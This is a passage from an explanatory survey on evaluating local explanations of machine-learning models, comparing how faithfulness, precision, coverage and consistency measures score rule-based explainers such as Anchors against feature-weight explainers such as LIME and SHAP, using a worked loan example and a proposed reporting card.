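The CFIRE paper held the conversion to rules fixed and varied the explainer, comparing Kernel SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients on F1, precision, coverage and number of rules. A single explainer was best on all four measures for only 120 of 696 networks. Of those 120 cases, Kernel SHAP was best in 52 percent, Integrated Gradients in 27 percent and LIME in 21 percent. Kernel SHAP was also most often best on F1, coverage and number of rules individually, but the three explainers were about equal on precision. The comparison is a fair test of which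 explainer picks out features that make good rules, but it doesn't test whether the sizes of the weights are right.

### Turning rules into weights

A rule can also be converted into feature weights. The simplest method gives every feature in the rule the same weight and all other features zero. For the loan rule, income and past default would each get a weight of one half, and age would get zero.

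A researcher could now apply the tests designed for LIME and SHAP, but the weights leave out the rule's thresholds and which side of them it covers. "Income over 40,000" and "income of 40,000 or less" both become a weight on income. Tied weights are also a problem in a deletion test, which has to remove features in some order. In the earlier loan example, removing income first gave an area of 0.46 under the curve, and removing past default first would give 0.53. Nothing in the rule favors either order, so its score would depend on how the software breaks the tie.

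Bobek and Nalepa use SHAP's weights rather than inventing new ones. Their "SHAP consistency" is the average SHAP importance of the features that a rule uses. If we use the loan applicant's weights in place of SHAP's, the loan rule would score (0.40 + 0.20)/2, or 0.30. The one-condition rule "if income over 40,000, then repayment" would score 0.40, even though it leaves out a feature that matters. The measure therefore favours short rules about the single most important feature.

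This measure also takes SHAP as the standard, and LUX had already used SHAP weights to choose its splits, so LUX was almost certain to rank first. Anchors has a consistency of 0.00 with no variation on at least 19 datasets, though its fidelity on each was above 0.5. A rule about unimportant features would normally get a small positive score, so the zeros seem more likely to come from rules with no conditions or from a failure to match feature names between the two programs.

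### Keeping separate scores

A third option is to leave each form as it is and score it with its own measures. The loan rule would keep its precision and coverage scores, and the list of weights would keep its deletion area. Nothing is lost or added, but the two sets of scores have no common scale, so they can't show which explanation is better.

The hit score that Guidotti and colleagues used for LORE and LIME partly avoids this problem because it compares the classes that the two surrogates predict, which needs no conversion. But a person who reads a LIME explanation usually sees only a few of the linear model's weights, so a good hit score doesn't guarantee that the reader could make the same prediction.

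Tests with people can compare both forms on one task, because each person decides how to use the explanation. But which explainer does best may depend on what the researchers measure. In the film-review study by Cesarini and colleagues, people responded fastest with Anchors, but almost none of them trusted it more than the other explainers.

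## Agreement between measures and proposals for common reporting

If measures with the same aim always ranked explainers in the same order, it would matter little which of them a paper reported. Researchers check this with a rank correlation. The usual version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n · (n² − 1))

where n is the number of explainers and d is the difference between an explainer's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With four explainers, swapping the top two gives 0.8, and moving the first to third place gives 0.4.

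### Seventeen measures on documents

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 17 measures to 13 explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They tested the explainers on four models and eight datasets of documents such as letters, forms and receipts. The models classified the documents, labelled words in them or answered questions about them.

Nine of the measures were meant to test faithfulness. Five of these correlated strongly with one another, and all five are based on how the model's output changes when features are removed. A sixth, sensitivity-N, correlated with other faithfulness measures at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none.

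Monotonicity is a yes-or-no measure, and a little noise was enough to make the result "no" most of the time. Infidelity gave nearly all the explainers the same score. Neither measure seems to have captured a different aspect of faithfulness, and Saifullah and colleagues judged both unsuitable for these models.

The other five may agree strongly partly because the researchers used the same replacement values for removed features throughout. In the loan example, changing the replacement income alone reversed the result of a deletion test. Scores from papers that use different replacement values could therefore agree less than these correlations suggest.

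Three complexity measures that use only the weights correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, which also queries the model, had almost no correlation with them.

### Six measures on tables

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) reported that faithfulness measures don't agree on tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) gives more detail. It used LIME, SHAP and two methods that draw a curve for each feature (partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects) to explain four kinds of model on 13 real datasets.

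They also proposed their own measure. It adds up the feature effects in an explanation to make a predictor, then checks how much of the variation in the black box's predictions this predictor reproduces on unseen data. The second column below gives the average rank correlation between this measure and five older ones, calculated separately for each model and data split.

The other columns show a different test, which counted how often each measure rated an intact explanation above a damaged one. Selbæk and Hammer damaged the explanations either by adding heavy noise to the curves or by shuffling each curve's values, so that effects were attached to the wrong feature values. Guessing would score 50 percent.

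| Measure | Correlation with rebuilt predictions | Intact preferred to noisy (%) | Intact preferred to shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt predictions | – | 98.1 | 99.5 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.45 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Infidelity | 0.43 | 96.2 | 34.7 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.04 | 96.1 | 95.6 |
| Sparseness | 0.01 | 36.4 | 29.1 |
| Complexity | 0.00 | 33.8 | 28.3 |

Infidelity usually gave the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one. Selbæk and Hammer say this is because shuffling doesn't change the sizes of the effects, and infidelity is largely a test of size. Sparseness and complexity did badly throughout, but that is a failure only if they are read as scores for faithfulness. They measure how concentrated the weights are, and a wrong explanation can be very concentrated.

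Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, detected nearly all the damaged explanations. That is much easier than choosing between two reasonable explanations, and the measure's ranking of the four intact methods was almost unrelated to how well they reproduced the model.

The correlations also depend on how they are calculated. Pooling all datasets and models lowered the figure for infidelity from 0.43 to 0.12 and raised the one for faithfulness correlation from 0.45 to 0.63. Someone choosing an explainer for one model needs the unpooled figures.

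Neither study includes a rule-based explainer. The CFIRE experiments provide a small example for rules, in which CFIRE had higher precision than Anchors but a lower F1 score on the same blood-donation network.

### Two correct answers to one question

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that these measures disagree because they test different claims. For example, "Her income explains the approval" could mean that the prediction depended on her income, or that her income was enough to produce it.

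Comprehensiveness tests the first claim. It is the drop in the model's probability when the named features are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency tests the second, and is the drop when only the named features are kept, so lower is better. Suppose a loan applicant also has a guarantor, and the black box gives these probabilities of repayment:

| Information available | Probability |
|---|---|
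| Everything | 0.90 |
| Everything except income | 0.72 |
| Everything except the guarantor | 0.88 |
| Only income | 0.50 |
| Only the guarantor | 0.70 |

An explanation that names income has a comprehensiveness of 0.18 and a sufficiency of 0.40, while one that names the guarantor has a comprehensiveness of 0.02 and a sufficiency of 0.20. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so the income explanation scores better on the first measure and the guarantor explanation on the second. This disagreement is not due to an error in either measure.

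Shanklin and colleagues prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can each reverse the ranking given by either of the others. They recommend choosing a measure to suit the explanation's purpose, and they apply this advice to US credit law, which requires lenders to state the principal reasons for refusing an application. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using a form of Shapley value to select these reasons.

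Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor the notice names. The notice is reasonable if it is meant to divide up responsibility for the refusal, but poor if it is meant to help the applicant find the error that hurt her most. Shanklin and colleagues find that the law doesn't settle which purpose should determine the reasons given.

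### When the explanations disagree

Measures can also agree perfectly while explanations conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the explainers disagree.

The interviewees mostly compared the top features, their order and their signs. All but one thought that the sizes of weights from different methods couldn't be compared. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures of agreement. The simplest is

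feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If one explainer lists income, past default and age, and another lists past default, income and savings, their feature agreement is 2/3. Their rank agreement, which counts only shared features in the same position, is zero.

In a later survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

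Explainers with good faithfulness scores can still produce different explanations of the same model, as the three that stood out in *DocXEval* did. For one set of scanned documents, the model's attention weights placed up to 80 percent of the most important features in the image, while Integrated Gradients placed most of them in the text.

Agreement between two explainers doesn't show that their explanations are correct, since both can make the same mistake. LIME and SHAP can also disagree without either being wrong, because they estimate different quantities.

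### Sufficiency and consistency for any explanation

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) tried to define faithfulness for rules, weights and examples at once, in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. For a black box f and an explained input x, they define two scores:

consistency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for inputs x′ that receive the same explanation as x

sufficiency(x) = probability that f(x′) = f(x), for inputs x′ to which the explanation of x applies

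Here x′ comes from the population on which people will use the explainer. Averaging over x gives a score for the explainer as a whole. (This sufficiency is a share of matching predictions, so higher is better, and it has little in common with the sufficiency in the guarantor example.)

When the loan rule explains a prediction that an applicant will repay, sufficiency is 24/25, or 96 percent. This is also the rule's precision, and Dasgupta and colleagues show that sufficiency and precision are equal for any anchor. That holds only if both are measured on the same inputs, but the original Anchors search measures precision on artificial ones.

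Consistency can differ from sufficiency. If the explainer uses the loan rule to explain only ten of the 25 applicants it covers, and the black box predicts repayment for all ten, consistency is 1.0. In a real case from the Adult dataset, an explainer gave the same anchor to 2,364 people, all with the same prediction, so its consistency was 1.0. The anchor applied to 7,438 people, of whom 7,049 had that prediction, so its sufficiency was 0.95.

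The framework is much less useful for feature weights. Measuring sufficiency requires knowing which other people an explanation applies to, and LIME and SHAP don't specify that, so Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only the consistency of these two methods. SHAP's weights and a fixed base value add up to the model's output, so two people with identical weights must get the same output. Dasgupta and colleagues use this to prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, which isn't guaranteed for LIME.

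I don't think SHAP's perfect consistency score is a strong reason to use it, because an explainer that always attributed the whole difference from the base value to the applicant's age would also score perfectly.

Consistency is also hard to measure, because two people rarely have exactly the same weights and the proposed estimator gives zero to any explanation that occurs only once. On the adult data, SHAP's estimated consistency was 0.02, although the true value is 1. Rounding the weights to one digit raised the estimate to 0.95, while keeping only their signs gave 0.68 and keeping only their order gave 0.15. The published score therefore depends mainly on how researchers group the weights.

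Large sets of rules have the same problem. The researchers used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both model and explanation, so the true consistency was again 1, but they needed 4,300 people to get an estimate of 0.9.

The ranking of explainers can also depend on the population they are tested on. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult test data into two groups with different shares of high earners and compared four explainers. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885).

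### A catalogue and a card

Other proposals try to describe the existing measures better without changing them. Dembinsky and colleagues' VXAI framework groups measures by what they compute. Its online catalogue, hosted by DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, helps readers find related measures that have different names.

Measures in the same group can still give different numbers. The catalogue's entry on overlap includes both how often several rules cover the same case and how many rules share the same or similar predicates. The two earlier loan rules that divide applicants with no past default by income never cover the same applicant, but they share one of their two predicates.

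Gipiškis and Kurasova propose an "XAI Evaluation Card", a one-page form to accompany any paper that introduces a measure. Their review of eleven surveys identified five recurring faults:

- Papers introduce measures without declaring which property they target.
- They report results without the context in which those results are valid.
- Few test how sensitive or stable a new measure is.
- They rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between measures.
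- Many measures have no available code.

The card has fields for each of these and for "gaming risk", which is how an explainer could score well without giving better explanations. For rules, this field would be a useful place to note that precision rises easily when coverage shrinks.

The form has no field for the formula or for whether a high score is good. The filled-in example, which covers the deletion test, shows why both are needed. It describes an explainer gaming the test to get a "high" score by making the model's confidence drop. But under the usual formula, a drop in confidence reduces the area under the curve, and a smaller area is better. A reader who combined the filled-in form with published areas could rank the explainers backwards.

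### What shared software accepts

Shared software would make scores easier to reproduce, but the main packages require feature weights. Pereira and colleagues compare five packages, of which Quantus offers the most measures, 27. They describe Quantus, AIX360, TorchRay and Captum as accepting any explanation that is a list of feature importances. LEAF accepts only LIME and SHAP.

OpenXAI, another benchmark, has the same limitation in two of its main measures. One perturbs the highest-ranked features and checks that the prediction changes, and the other perturbs the remaining features and checks that the prediction stays the same. The loan rule names two features without ranking them. A tester could perturb both together, but the score would not reflect the 40,000 threshold.

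Users can convert rules into weights first. In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) give each feature in an anchor a weight equal to the share of cases outside the anchor's range for that feature. The loan rule would get 0.60 for income and 0.50 for past default, because 40 of the 100 applicants earn over 40,000 and 50 have no past default. These weights break the tie, but they measure how unusual each condition is, not how much the black box relies on it.

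### One scale or several

Without a common scale, a new method can easily look good, because a designer who can pick from dozens of measures will usually find one on which it wins. Stefanowski complains that researchers keep introducing explainers with too few comparisons and too narrow a set of measures, and likens this to the "illusion of progress" that the statistician David Hand saw in research on classifiers. If researchers agreed on one scale, readers could see when a new method did worse than existing ones.

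Users also have to choose between types of explanation. A lender that can send only one explanation with each refusal must choose between rules and weights, and without a ranking it would choose without evidence. How well an explanation reproduces the black box's predictions could plausibly serve as the common scale, because Selbæk and Hammer's test works for any explanation that can be written as a function of the features.

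The argument against a single score for both rules and weights is that people use them to answer different questions. An applicant needs a rule to find out whether others with her record would also be approved, but weights to find out what moved her own score most. A single score requires someone to choose how much each question should count, and nothing about the black box determines that choice.

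Suppose a predictor based on the loan rule gives the 25 covered applicants their group's average prediction (24/25) and the other 75 theirs (36/75). It would account for only 18 percent of the variation in the black box's predictions. The rule would get this low score mostly because it doesn't apply to those 75 people. Selbæk and Hammer also build their predictors from separate effects for each feature, which can't fully represent the "and" in a rule.

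Their scale also ranks explainers differently depending on the dataset. SHAP beat partial dependence plots on 12 of the 13 real datasets but lost to them on all five artificial ones with independent features.

Stefanowski describes a compromise, developed for counterfactual explanations, that discards only the options that are worse on every count. The ones left form a Pareto front. Take four loan rules, scored on coverage and precision against the black box:

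| Rule | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature of one applicant | 1 | 100 |
| Loan rule with a third predicate | 10 | 90 |
| Loan rule | 25 | 96 |
| Repayment for everyone | 100 | 60 |

The loan rule scores better than the three-predicate version on both measures, so that version is eliminated. The other three remain, including two that no one would want to use. The method avoids an arbitrary weighting of the two measures, but someone still has to make the final choice.

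I find the case against a universal scale stronger, though a common scale may still be possible for a particular job. A lender whose staff need to predict the black box's decisions can test how well they do so with rules and with weights. But it shouldn't treat the winner as the better explanation for applicants.

### A reporting card for the loan rule

Researchers can agree on what to report without agreeing on a scale. Gipiškis and Kurasova's card describes a measure, so a published score needs some further entries. For the loan rule, they could look like this:

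| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | If no past default and income over 40,000, then repayment |
| Purpose | To describe the black box's predictions, not to replace it |
| Reference label | The black box's predictions |
| Inputs | 100 real applicants, each counted once |
| Coverage (higher is better) | 25 of 100 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 24 of 25; the true value could plausibly be as low as 82% |
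| Fidelity (higher is better) | 63 of 100, with uncovered applicants labelled as defaulters |
| F1 (higher is better) | 0.56, with repayment as the positive class and the same fallback |
| Width | Two predicates |
| Gaming risk | Extra predicates can raise precision by leaving almost nobody covered |
| Known limits | No information about 75 applicants; the black box is wrong about at least four of the 25 covered |
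| Still missing | Version of the black box; explainer, settings and random seed; whether these 100 applicants helped to produce the rule |

The most useful addition would be the raw counts, which take up very little space:

| Applicants | Predicted repayment | Predicted default | Actual repayment | Actual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 24 | 1 | 20 | 5 |
| Uncovered | 36 | 39 | 45 | 30 |

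A reader can recalculate coverage, precision, fidelity, F1, AUROC and kappa from these eight numbers, against either reference label and with either fallback. If a paper used an unusual convention, readers would no longer have to guess.

The last row of the card can't be filled in from the counts, and it could change how much readers should trust the 96 percent precision. If the explainer picked this rule because it happened to fit these 100 applicants, the rule will probably be less precise on the next 100.
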